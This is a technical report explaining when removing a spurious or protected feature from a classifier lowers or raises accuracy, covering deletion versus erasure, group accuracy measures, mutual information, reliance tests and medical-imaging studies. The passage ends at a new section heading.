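# When removing a spurious feature hurts accuracy: task biasedness and the cost of debiasing classifiers

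## What it means to remove a feature, and how accuracy is counted

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cows and camels, or comments into toxic and acceptable. The correct class for an input is its label, Y. A classifier learns from labelled examples, and it can pick up anything that predicts the label in them, whether or not its developers intended it to. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) retells the standard case. Photographers mostly find cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier can learn the colour of the ground and then mistake a cow on sand for a camel. Developers who notice this usually want to remove the feature, and researchers call doing so debiasing.

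Debiasing sometimes raises accuracy and sometimes lowers it, even when the features are of the same kind, such as words. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. These classifiers often rely on surface patterns such as negation words or the number of words the two sentences share. Making two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, rely less on these patterns raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on HANS, a test set in which shared words are a poor guide to the right answer. In sentiment classifiers, however, they found no surface pattern that the classifiers relied on, and debiasing against the candidate patterns did not help. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, masked terms for social identities, such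 as "gay" or "Chinese", in a classifier of toxic comments, and accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%.

The difference is partly due to the tests. HANS contains many cases in which the cue misleads, while the toxic comments came from the same pool as the training data, where the cue still predicts the label. The difference is also partly due to the task, because some labels depend on the feature. Khani and Liang found comments that are toxic about one identity and harmless about another, so masking the identity term hides information needed to label them. The degree to which a task requires the feature is called its task biasedness, which also has a formal definition. Khani and Liang also found comments that annotators had mislabelled, such as "username is gay", which was marked as toxic. If a classifier drops the identity term, it may label such a comment correctly and have that counted as an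 error.

### Two complaints about a feature

The suspect feature, S, is the one someone proposes to remove. The core features, C, are those that bear on the label for the reasons the task's designers intended. When the task is to tell cows from camels, C is the animal and S is the ground it stands on. People object to S for two different reasons.

The first is that S is spurious: it correlates with the label in the data, but nobody expects it to do so reliably elsewhere. A classifier that uses such a feature has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data and fails where the correlation no longer holds. Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang show why that definition is awkward here with the example of the height of the tide and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, since both follow the moon, yet each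 predicts the other quite well and will continue to do so. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they coded, only 12 used a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 44% of the papers, was that it fails to generalise. Other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%) and that a human would not use it (18%), and a paper could count under several headings. Bell and Wang also point out that researchers rarely name the data to which a correlation ought to generalise. They need to do so for the term to be informative, because any correlation fails on some data.

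The second ground is that S is a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as race or sex whose use in decisions is restricted by law or ethics. Using S can then be illegitimate even if it predicts the label well. Harm to people, a broader category, came up in 28% of the papers. A plain-language account of Khani and Liang's work from Stanford AI Lab gives an example of each ground. For robustness, a prediction should stay the same when the background of a photograph changes, and for fairness, it should stay the same when the identity term in a comment changes.

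Whether a classifier should keep using a feature depends on why someone wants to remove it. Suppose S is race, and a hospital shows that S predicts the label equally well at every site where it will use the classifier. This resolves the concern about reliability, but not the objection of a patient who doesn't want race to enter the decision at all. Using the water behind a duck to classify it raises no such objection, so if ducks will still appear on water where the classifier is used, there is little reason to stop it from using the water.

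### Deletion, erasure and reduced reliance

"Removing" a feature can mean several operations, and they have very different costs.

Deletion takes S out of the input but leaves in everything correlated with it. A clear example is the set of coloured handwritten digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), where the task is to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9. The experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training set, 90% in another, and only 10% in the test set. An ordinary network scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. A network trained on greyscale copies scored 73.5% and 73.0%. Removing colour therefore lowered accuracy by 14 points on the training data and raised it by 56 points on the test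 data.

Greyscale images still carry information about colour, though, because shape is correlated with the label and the label with colour. Somebody who saw only a grey digit could guess its training colour correctly 65 to 70% of the time. Erasure would prevent this by changing the classifier's internal representation, R (the list of numbers into which a network turns its input before deciding), until nobody can predict S from it. In the digits, that means damaging the information about shape as well. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) state in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that no method can completely erase an attribute and keep all the other content if the two are statistically entangled. They add that linear erasure methods, which guard only against linear predictors, leave the attribute easy for a nonlinear predictor to recover. Stronger protection has its own drawbacks,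 which Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) track as erasure proceeds in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*.

A developer can also leave S in the input and make the predictions depend on it less. Ravuru and Srivastava left the cue in the text and retrained only the last layer of the network, using groups in which each combination of cue and label was equally common. *Invariant Risk Minimization* introduced a training method that, on the coloured digits, searches for a rule that holds equally well in both training sets. With the colours still visible, it reached 66.9% in the test, most of the way from 17.1% to the greyscale network's 73.0%.

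### Accuracy on which cases?

A case is matching if S points to the true label and conflicting if S points to a different label. The agreement rate, ρ, is the share of matching cases in a dataset. A classifier that uses S tends to do well on matching cases and badly on conflicting ones, so its accuracy depends on ρ.

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) formally sets out the usual refinement, which groups examples by their combination of label and value of S. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), average accuracy weights each group by its size in the training data. A balanced test set weights the groups equally. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy of the group with the lowest score. These measures can differ widely. On Waterbirds, a benchmark in which water birds mostly appear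 over water and land birds over land, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that standard training gave 90.7% average accuracy and 64.9% worst-group accuracy.

Removing a feature can look helpful by one measure of accuracy and harmful by another. Khani and Liang trained a small network to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph is wearing lipstick. They supplied a separate yes-or-no entry for earrings as S, then deleted that entry but left the photograph unchanged, so any earrings in it remained. The last row of the table follows from their group figures.

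| Group | Share of data | Accuracy with S | Accuracy without S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Average, weighted by share | | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Average, groups weighted equally | | 73.3% | 77.6% |

Depending on how accuracy is counted, the deletion lowered it by one point, raised it by about four, or raised it by nearly 26 for the worst-off group. The large gains reported in debiasing papers are often for the worst-off group. *Let Samples Speak* (2025), for example, reports a rise of 15.25 points in worst-group accuracy from neutralising spurious features. That is a real gain for that group, but it does not show whether total errors will go up or down. The gain can come with lower accuracy on matching cases. When *Escaping the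 SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that process images and text on a growing variety of misleading cases, accuracy rose on cases of that sort and fell on ordinary ones.

A developer needs the classifier to be accurate on the deployment distribution, the mix of cases it will be used on. Average accuracy estimates this if that mix resembles the training data. Worst-group accuracy gives a lower bound if the mix might shift towards the hardest group, and it also matters in itself where each group is owed decent treatment.

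### Measuring how much S tells about the label

Agreement rates are easy to read but can mislead when one label is common. If 95% of comments are harmless, about 95% of the comments containing a word unrelated to toxicity will be harmless too. Mutual information avoids this problem, which *Towards Real World Debiasing* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) raises as an objection to measures based on simple conditional probabilities.

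It starts from entropy, the uncertainty in a quantity, measured in bits: H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). Two equally likely classes have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one quantity on learning another:

I(Y;S) = H(Y) − H(Y|S)

Here H(Y|S) is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, once S is known. Take two balanced classes and ρ = 0.9:

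| | S points to class 1 | S points to class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Label is class 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Label is class 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Before anyone looks at S, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards the odds are 90 to 10 one way or the other, and −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 comes to about 0.47 bits. So I(Y;S) is about 0.53 bits. At ρ = 0.5 it would be zero. For N balanced classes, each with its own value of S, Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, give the general formula:

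I(Y;S) = log₂ N + ρ log₂ ρ + (1 − ρ) log₂[(1 − ρ)/(N − 1)]

An agreement rate of 0.9 is normal for a benchmark but high for data that nobody built to be biased. Wang and colleagues counted the cases whose value of S shifts the odds of the labels by more than a low threshold. These made up all the cases in the benchmarks, but only 8% in COCO, a large collection of web photographs that links men with skateboards, and 15% in COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for people convicted of crimes. Most cases in these two datasets therefore neither match nor conflict strongly.

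Mutual information also lets us define complete erasure exactly, as I(R;S) = 0. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that a perfectly erased version of R retains at most H(R|S) bits about the original, which is the variation in R among inputs with the same S. This bound counts all information, whether or not a given task needs it, so a representation can come close to the bound and still have lost the bits the task needs.

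### A running example

Suppose there are two balanced classes. The core features, C, determine the label in 80% of cases and give no information about it in the other 20%. In training, S agrees with the label 90% of the time, whether or not C determines it. A developer can use S alone, use C and fall back on S when C gives no information, or delete S and use C, guessing in those cases. The table gives the accuracy of each option at three rates of agreement between S and the label after deployment.

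| Policy | S agrees 90% | S agrees 50% | S agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| S alone | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| C, with S as a fallback | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| S removed | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The fallback policy gets the settled 80% of cases right and a share ρ of the remaining 20%, so its accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2ρ. Without S, the classifier guesses on the open cases and gets half of them right, so its accuracy is 0.9 for any ρ. Removing S therefore lowers accuracy by 8 points when ρ = 0.9, leaves it unchanged when ρ = 0.5, and raises it by 8 points when ρ = 0.1, though only the data differ between these cases. The fallback policy scores 100% on cases where S matches the label and 80% on cases where it conflicts, while removal scores 90% on both. Someone who cared only about the worst-off group would remove S even when ρ = 0.9.

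The break-even point need not be 50%. In the lipstick data, 67.8% of cases match, and deleting the earrings entry lowered accuracy by about 5 points on those cases and raised it by nearly 8 on the rest. On these figures, removal would start to improve overall accuracy once agreement fell below roughly 60%, provided the make-up of each group stayed the same. Whether agreement is likely to fall depends on why S and the label go together.

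In the example, the marginal dependence, I(Y;S), is the information S alone provides about the label, which is 0.53 bits in training. The conditional dependence, I(Y;S|C), is the information S adds once the core features are known. S adds nothing in the settled cases and 0.53 bits in the open 20%, for an average of about 0.11 bits. A developer who looked only at the marginal dependence would overestimate fivefold what S contributes alongside C. When the conditional dependence is zero, deleting S does not reduce an ideal classifier's accuracy, however strong the marginal dependence, but it can still reduce a trained classifier's accuracy.

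"Removed" in the table means deleted, not erased. C and S are both tied to the label, so C carries about 0.42 bits about S, and any representation built from C that helps predict Y also helps predict S. Erasure would reduce the prediction of S to chance on the training data, which would also reduce accuracy on Y from 90% to 50%.

The table omits the policy of reversing the use of S when its link to the label flips. Mutual information ignores direction, so a feature that agrees with the label 10% of the time carries the same 0.53 bits as one that agrees 90% of the time. A developer who learned that the link had flipped could reverse the classifier's use of S and score 98% again. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) reports a method that finds the new direction without new labels, using predictions from the stable features as a guide. Its synthetic data had a stable feature that was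 right 75% of the time and an unstable one that agreed with the label 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training scored 9.9%, a method that ignores the unstable feature scored 74.9%, and the adaptive method scored 89.2%. The adaptive method's theoretical guarantee requires the two features to be independent of each other once the label is known.

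## Testing whether the classifier relies on the feature

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists these drains among the documented shortcuts in medical imaging. A classifier that relies on the drain can score well in testing and still miss patients who have not been treated yet. Another classifier trained on the same X-rays might have learned what a collapsed lung looks like. The correlation between drain and diagnosis is the same for both, so a developer cannot use it to determine which kind of classifier they have.

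### Four tests of reliance

Developers can compare matching cases with conflicting ones, change only S, test on balanced data, or retrain on data where S correlates differently with the label. The table gives the result of each test in the running example, where C determines the label in 80% of cases. The last row assumes that a classifier retrained on data in which S agrees with the label half the time would learn to use C.

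| | S alone | C, with S as a fallback | S removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on matching cases | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy on conflicting cases | 0% | 80% | 90% |
| Predictions that change when S flips | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Accuracy on balanced data | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Gain on balanced data from retraining | 40 points | 0 | 0 |

Comparing matching with conflicting cases is the easiest test, since it needs only a record of S for each test case. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph is wearing heavy makeup, with gender as S. On a test set with equal numbers in each group, it scored 62.0% overall and 33.8% on conflicting cases, which implies about 90% on matching ones. If the conflicting photographs were just hard to classify, the network would still get about half of them right. It got two thirds of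 them wrong, so it is probably using gender or something correlated with it.

Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because a classifier that ignores S could also do worse on conflicting cases. These cases are rare in training, they may be harder for other reasons, and annotators may have mislabelled more of them.

Changing S avoids this problem by comparing each case with an altered copy of itself. In text, this can be as simple as swapping one identity term for another. Altering images requires a generative model. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, trained one to redraw chest X-rays with a different value of a sensitive attribute, such as self-reported race, then tested statistically whether a diagnostic classifier's predictions changed. On synthetic data, the method flagged 96.1% of biased classifiers and 22.0% of fair ones. At those rates, if one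 classifier in ten were biased, about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

The method also assumes that an image consists of the attribute plus other factors that are independent of it. That assumption is doubtful for an attribute like age, which affects the heart and bones. If a generator makes a patient look older and also adds signs of disease, a classifier that reads those signs correctly will appear to rely on age.

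Developers who don't know what S is can look for a small, realistic change that flips the classifier's prediction, then check which feature changed. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used a generator to find such changes. Given a photograph of someone not smiling, the generator made a watermark in the corner more opaque and left the mouth unchanged, which suggested that the smile classifier relied on the watermark.

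A balanced test set gives the accuracy to expect if S stopped predicting the label, but it can miss partial reliance on S. In the running example, the fallback policy scores 90% on balanced data, the same as it would without S, because its gains on matching cases cancel its losses on conflicting ones. A low score is also ambiguous, since it may reflect a hard task rather than reliance on S. To tell which, a developer needs to compare the classifier with one trained on data without the correlation.

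This is the retraining test, which uses the most resources. It measures how the correlation affected learning, so it is more informative about the training data than about a particular classifier. The retrained classifier can also differ in other ways, for example because the developer discarded some data to balance the rest.

### Malignant and benign bias

Nam and colleagues used the retraining test in 2020 to show that a strong correlation does not always produce a shortcut. They coloured handwritten digits in ten colours, so that each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained to classify the digit scored 50.3% on balanced data, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on images without the correlation. They then made colour the label and the digit the suspect feature. The correlation was equally strong, but this network scored 99.97%, compared with 100%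 without the correlation.

The same happened with photographs of objects in which each kind of object usually came with its own kind of image distortion. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 22.7% for networks trained to name the object, but only from 99.6% to 98.3% for networks trained to name the distortion. Nam and colleagues called a bias malignant if training on the biased data lowers accuracy on balanced data, and benign otherwise. They attributed malignant bias to the suspect feature being easier to learn than the intended one. Colour is easier to learn than shape, so a network can learn colour in place of shape, but not the reverse.

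If the swap were the only evidence, this explanation would be nearly circular, because the main sign that colour is easier is that the network used it. Changes in the loss (the error measure that training reduces) provide separate evidence. When the bias was malignant, the loss on matching cases fell quickly to nearly zero. The loss on conflicting cases rose at first, and began to fall only once the network had almost finished learning the matching cases. When the bias was benign, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable. A developer who knows which cases conflict can therefore look for a shortcut while the network is still training.

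The damage from a malignant bias grew steeply with the agreement rate ρ. On balanced data, the digit networks scored 77.6% after training at ρ = 0.95, 62.3% at 0.98, 50.3% at 0.99 and 35.3% at 0.995. Nam and colleagues also used the order of learning to reduce the bias without labels for S. They trained one network to exaggerate whatever it learned early, and a second with more weight on the cases where the first had high loss. At ρ = 0.99 this raised accuracy on balanced digits from 50.3% to 74.0%, still far below 96.4%.

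A classifier can count as benign and still rely on S. The fallback policy in the running example would count as benign because retraining does not improve its performance on balanced data, yet flipping S changes a fifth of its predictions. People would object to those predictions if S is a protected attribute.

### How a simple feature suppresses a harder one

It is hard to define what makes one feature easier than another in photographs. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a case simple enough for a proof. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on the first two: Y = −x₁x₂, so it is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither number gives any information about the label by itself, so a network has to learn their combination, C. The third number, S, equals the label in a share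 ρ of cases, and the remaining numbers are noise. S is simpler than C in the precise sense that a linear rule can use S but not C.

They analysed a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Early in training, the weights for both features grow at a similar percentage rate. But the weights for S also get a push at each step that is roughly √d times larger, so they grow faster at first, and the network soon predicts from S alone.

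After that, S starts to block the learning of C. This loss has a large gradient on cases the network gets wrong and almost none on cases it confidently gets right, so once the network is confident about matching cases, which are nearly all the data, little gradient is left to drive the learning of C. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that accuracy then approaches 100% on matching cases and 0% on conflicting ones as d grows. This happens even with enough examples to learn C if S were absent.

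The proof requires an extreme correlation, in which the share of conflicting cases shrinks towards zero as d grows. In simulations where that share was fixed and large enough, the network did eventually learn C. Its errors on conflicting cases brought the weights for S back down, and some neurons then learned C. The network never dropped S, though, and ended up with separate groups of neurons for the two features.

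For an idealised single neuron, they also derived how fast C grows once S has settled. In this report's letters, the rate is

2ρ(1 − ρ) ln[ρ/(1 − ρ)]

This comes to about 0.40 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.09 at ρ = 0.99, so C emerges more than four times more slowly when conflicting cases drop from one in ten to one in a hundred. This fits the steep fall in Nam and colleagues' digit scores, although their networks were deeper and their features less tidy.

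### Where in the network shortcuts arise

In the extreme case of the proof, the network never learns C, so changing how its last layer weighs the features would not help. Networks for real images seem to retain more of C. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) took four image networks already trained on a large general collection of photographs and trained each one further on a clean version of a dataset, in which S did not predict the label, and on a skewed version, in which it almost always did. S was a watermark in the corner of object photographs, the background in Waterbirds, or gender in a hair-colour task.

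When S was predictive in 127 of every 128 images, the skewed data considerably raised error rates on clean test images. ResNet-18's error rate on Waterbirds, for example, rose from 2.1% to 18.2%. The size of the increase also depended on the network. The strongest watermark raised the error rate of VGG-11, an older design, from 7.2% to 52.4%, and that of the more modern ConvNeXt-T from 1.9% to 11.6%.

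To find where the extra errors came from, Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained hybrids in which some blocks learned from clean data and the others from skewed data, with everything else the same. No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. The first block contributed little, and where S mattered most depended on what S was. In DeiT-Ti, about 80% of the watermark's effect had entered by the third block. Gender entered later. In all four networks, 59% to 65% of its effect came from the fifth block. That is plausible, since a watermark is a simple local pattern and gender is a combination of many cues.

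By contrast, when only the last block, a single linear layer, was trained on clean data, 67% to 88% of the extra errors disappeared. Tsoy and Konstantinov describe this as the last layer forgetting the core features. But those features must still have been available in R, or a clean last layer could not have used them. This helps explain why Ravuru and Srivastava could reduce reliance on surface patterns by retraining only the last layer.

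### Encoding an attribute without relying on it

If R contains both C and S, then finding S in R does not show that the classifier uses it. Researchers often look for S with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict S from R. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that probes could recover age, race and sex from networks that diagnose disease in chest X-rays, eye images and skin photographs. Such a result shows that the network encodes the attribute, and it leaves open whether the diagnoses depend on it. (Probes can also mislead developers who use them to check erasure, a problem for the choice of removal method.)

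*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. The networks were trained to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They were not trained to estimate age, yet a probe could estimate it from R with an average error of 11.9 years. Always guessing the mean age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained from the start to estimate age reached 6.4.

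They then added a second output that predicted age, and varied how strongly it influenced the layers it shared with the diagnosis output. A positive setting made the network encode more about age, and a negative setting made it encode less. They trained 125 networks this way to check whether those that encoded more about age were also less fair, meaning that their error rates varied more with the patient's age.

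In the original data, patients with effusion were on average about three years older than the others, and age encoding correlated only weakly with unfairness (rank correlation 0.22). When Brown and colleagues selectively dropped cases to widen the age gap to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, they found no significant relationship. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patient age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on the biased data.

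In a skin classifier, changing how much the network encoded about age made no significant difference to its fairness (p = 0.07), even though age looked like a shortcut. Acne patients in the data were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other conditions, the network encoded age strongly, and its performance on acne differed by up to 53% per decade. The nonsignificant result does not rule out a small effect, but it suggests that the performance gap came mostly from something else and that removing age would not have closed it.

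The method measures reliance only through its effect on fairness, so it would miss a network's use of age if that use changed error rates equally at every age. Brown and colleagues accept this deliberately, because age can be a legitimate clue to disease. They define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that alters fairness without considerably improving performance.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 24 patient characteristics in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 chest X-rays. For each characteristic, they removed from R whatever a linear rule could use to predict it, retrained a simple classifier on the remainder, and measured how much worse it detected ten conditions and other features of the X-rays. They scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case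 above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Characteristic | AUROC for predicting it from R | Average loss of AUROC on the findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to recover but made almost no difference to the findings, while heart failure was harder to recover and made the most difference. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding in the patients' records predicted the losses better than ease of recovery did, and explained about half of their variation. Correlations in the data are therefore a reasonable way to decide which features to test first, but they cannot replace the test.

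The small losses from removing sex and race only measure the classifier's linear use of them, since a nonlinear probe could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91 after the removal. Kim and colleagues also tested five characteristics with a nonlinear removal method and got the same ranking, with sex and race at the bottom. Removing sex or race still had an effect, about a fifth of that of removing heart failure. They also found that a classifier that doesn't rely on a characteristic can still perform unequally across groups. AUROC differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069, more than 30 times the loss from removing race.

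### Finding and fixing shortcuts with few conflicting cases

Most of these tests need conflicting cases, and a developer may have very few. Delzer and Bender reproduced this scarcity in their comparison of correction methods. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only eight training images and two validation images in each rare group. Almost none of the problem was visible in ordinary validation. On tissue images from two hospitals, where each hospital's colour cast was correlated with the presence of cancer, an uncorrected network scored 99.0% in validation and 55.3% on balanced data.

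They tried five corrections:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group.
- Group DRO trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups that have the highest loss.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in R that corresponds to S and removes it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and penalises the network for being sensitive to it.
- CFKD generates altered images that flip the network's prediction, asks a teacher for the correct labels, and adds the images that only fooled the network to the training data.

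The table gives average accuracy with the groups weighted equally. Methods that need group labels had the true ones. In the first four rows, S agreed with the label in 98% of training cases. In the fifth row, S was split evenly within one of the two classes.

| Task and suspect feature | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
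| Smiling; watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer; hospital | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer; hospital, one class balanced | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicle stage; follicle size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The uncorrected column fits the account that networks prefer features that are easier to learn. Networks relied almost entirely on background brightness and the watermark, and less on gender, which is harder to detect in a photograph.

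CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets, counting three that the table leaves out, but the comparison favoured it. Its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on unbiased data, which the other methods didn't have. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. DFR was at a disadvantage because it normally uses fresh data, but here it had to reuse 32 training images. The networks had usually already learned to classify these perfectly, which left almost nothing to correct. On the follicle images, where DFR had 93 images per group, it gained ten points.

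Every method except CFKD needs a group label for each image. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups with SpRAy, which makes a heatmap of the pixels behind each prediction and clusters similar heatmaps. SpRAy worked well for the plain squares and produced usable labels for five of the nine datasets. It failed completely on the blond-hair task, where it sorted the photographs by background colour instead of gender. In one version of the cancer data, it picked out images with a black bar across them. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they had to draw the clusters by hand, knowing in advance what they were looking for.

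Choosing between versions of a corrected network was unreliable even with the true labels. When a group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a poor network can get both right by luck. In one version of the blond-hair task, applying P-ClArC near the start of the network gave the best validation scores, but applying it in the middle gave the best test scores.

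## Finding why the label and the feature go together, and whether the link will last

Tests of reliance show whether a classifier uses S, but not whether it should. For accuracy, that depends on whether the link between S and the label will last after deployment, which depends on how the link arose.

### Four sources of a link

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes three reasons a label and a feature can go together, using the example of a classifier that looks for disease in chest X-rays and might pick up the patient's sex. Groups may differ in prevalence, which is how common the disease is. If the disease is more common in men, knowing the patient's sex helps when the image is unclear. Groups may also differ in presentation, which is how the disease shows itself. For instance, doctors might diagnose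 one group later, so the disease looks more severe in that group's X-rays. Groups may also differ in annotation, because hospitals with different diagnostic habits can label the same lungs differently.

A fourth source is selective data collection. A lender learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan, so its records don't show whether the people it turned away would have repaid. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) discusses this as the selective labels problem. If the lender was stricter with one group, the members of that group who got loans will be unusually creditworthy, and group membership will predict repayment in the records even if it doesn't among applicants.

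Differences in prevalence and presentation are the most likely to last because they concern the patients themselves, but they last only as long as their cause does. A physiological difference will probably still be there in ten years, whereas a difference due to late diagnosis may disappear once a clinic starts screening. A link that comes from annotation lasts as long as the same people do the labelling, so it will also appear in a test set they labelled, even though it can't be used to tell who is ill. A link that comes from selection lasts only if new cases pass through the same filter, which the lender's new applicants have not done.

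The data often cannot show which source is at work. Suppose 20% of one group has a condition, and a developer finds a recorded rate of about 10% in a second group. At least three histories would produce that figure:

| What happened in the second group | Recorded cases | Recorded rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The condition is rarer | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Annotators missed half the cases | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 20% |
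| Half the cases never entered the data | 100 of 900 | 11% | 20% |

A classifier that learns to expect fewer cases in the second group is right in the first row and wrong in the other two. The developer needs outside information to tell the three rows apart. Experts who relabel a sample without knowing the patients' group would find missed cases, and a population survey would find patients missing from the data. If the difference is real, Jones and colleagues leave it to a domain expert to decide whether using it is fair.

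### Why erasure can't raise accuracy if nothing changes

Jones and colleagues also proved a result they call futility, which concerns erasure. They define a dataset as unbiased if S adds nothing about the label once the core features are known, so that the conditional dependence I(Y;S|C) is zero. They distinguish an attribute such as sex from its traces in the image, but S stands for both here. They then set two requirements for an erased representation.

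Erasure is effective if it removes something, meaning that an ordinary network would have encoded S in training and the erased one does not:

I(R_ordinary;S) > I(R_erased;S) = 0

It is harmless if, on the test data, the erased representation still holds everything the input reveals about the label:

I(Y;R_erased) = I(Y;C,S)

With unlimited training data, a well-trained network encodes only what helps it predict the label. If S did not help beyond C, the network would not encode S, and erasure would have nothing to remove. One lemma therefore concludes that if erasure has an effect, I(Y;S|C) is above zero in the training data.

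The other lemma concerns the test data. The information that the whole input carries about the label is the sum of two parts, I(Y;C,S) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;S|C). Jones and colleagues argue that an erased representation can depend only on C, so it holds at most the first part. If erasure is harmless, meaning that the representation holds as much information about the label as the whole input, then I(Y;S|C) must be zero in the test data.

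If the training and test data share a distribution, I(Y;S|C) is the same in both. Erasing S is harmless only if this quantity is zero and effective only if it is above zero, so erasure can't be both. Anyone who erases S to improve accuracy is betting that the link between S and Y will weaken or disappear after training.

### Testing the proof on differing prevalence

The proof assumes unlimited data and that C and S are separable. Jones and colleagues discuss the first assumption. With too little data, a network may pick up S by accident, and erasure might then help by limiting what the network can learn.

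Separability causes more trouble. Suppose a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another equally large group, and the X-ray always shows it clearly. S then adds nothing to C, so the dataset counts as unbiased, and by the first lemma an ordinary network should encode nothing about the group. But a network that encodes the disease also encodes something about the group, because a patient with the disease is three times as likely to come from the first group as from the second. If that information is erased, any classifier built on the representation has to flag the same share of both groups, so it gets at least 10% of patients wrong, whereas deleting S from the input would not reduce accuracy.

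The second lemma fails when presentation differs between groups. For example, a blood test might read 0 for healthy people and 1 for sick people in one group, but 1 and 2 in another. The groups are the same size, and half of each is sick. If a developer deletes the group variable, S, a reading of 1 becomes ambiguous and the classifier gets a quarter of patients wrong. Subtracting 1 from the second group's readings gives a number that is independent of the group and classifies everyone correctly. This representation passes the test for erasure, but computing it requires S. Deletion therefore reduces accuracy here while erasure does not, the reverse of the X-ray case.

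Another argument still supports the conclusion. Suppose an erased representation held all the information about the label. If an ordinary network encodes only what it needs to predict the label, its representation could be computed from the erased one. The erased representation is independent of S, so anything computed from it is too. The ordinary network would therefore not have encoded S, and erasure would have removed nothing.

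Real networks can encode information they barely use. Kim and colleagues found, for example, that a chest X-ray network can encode a patient's sex strongly while barely using it for diagnosis. Removing such information can be nearly harmless, but it can't improve accuracy much.

### Erasure under a shift that experimenters control

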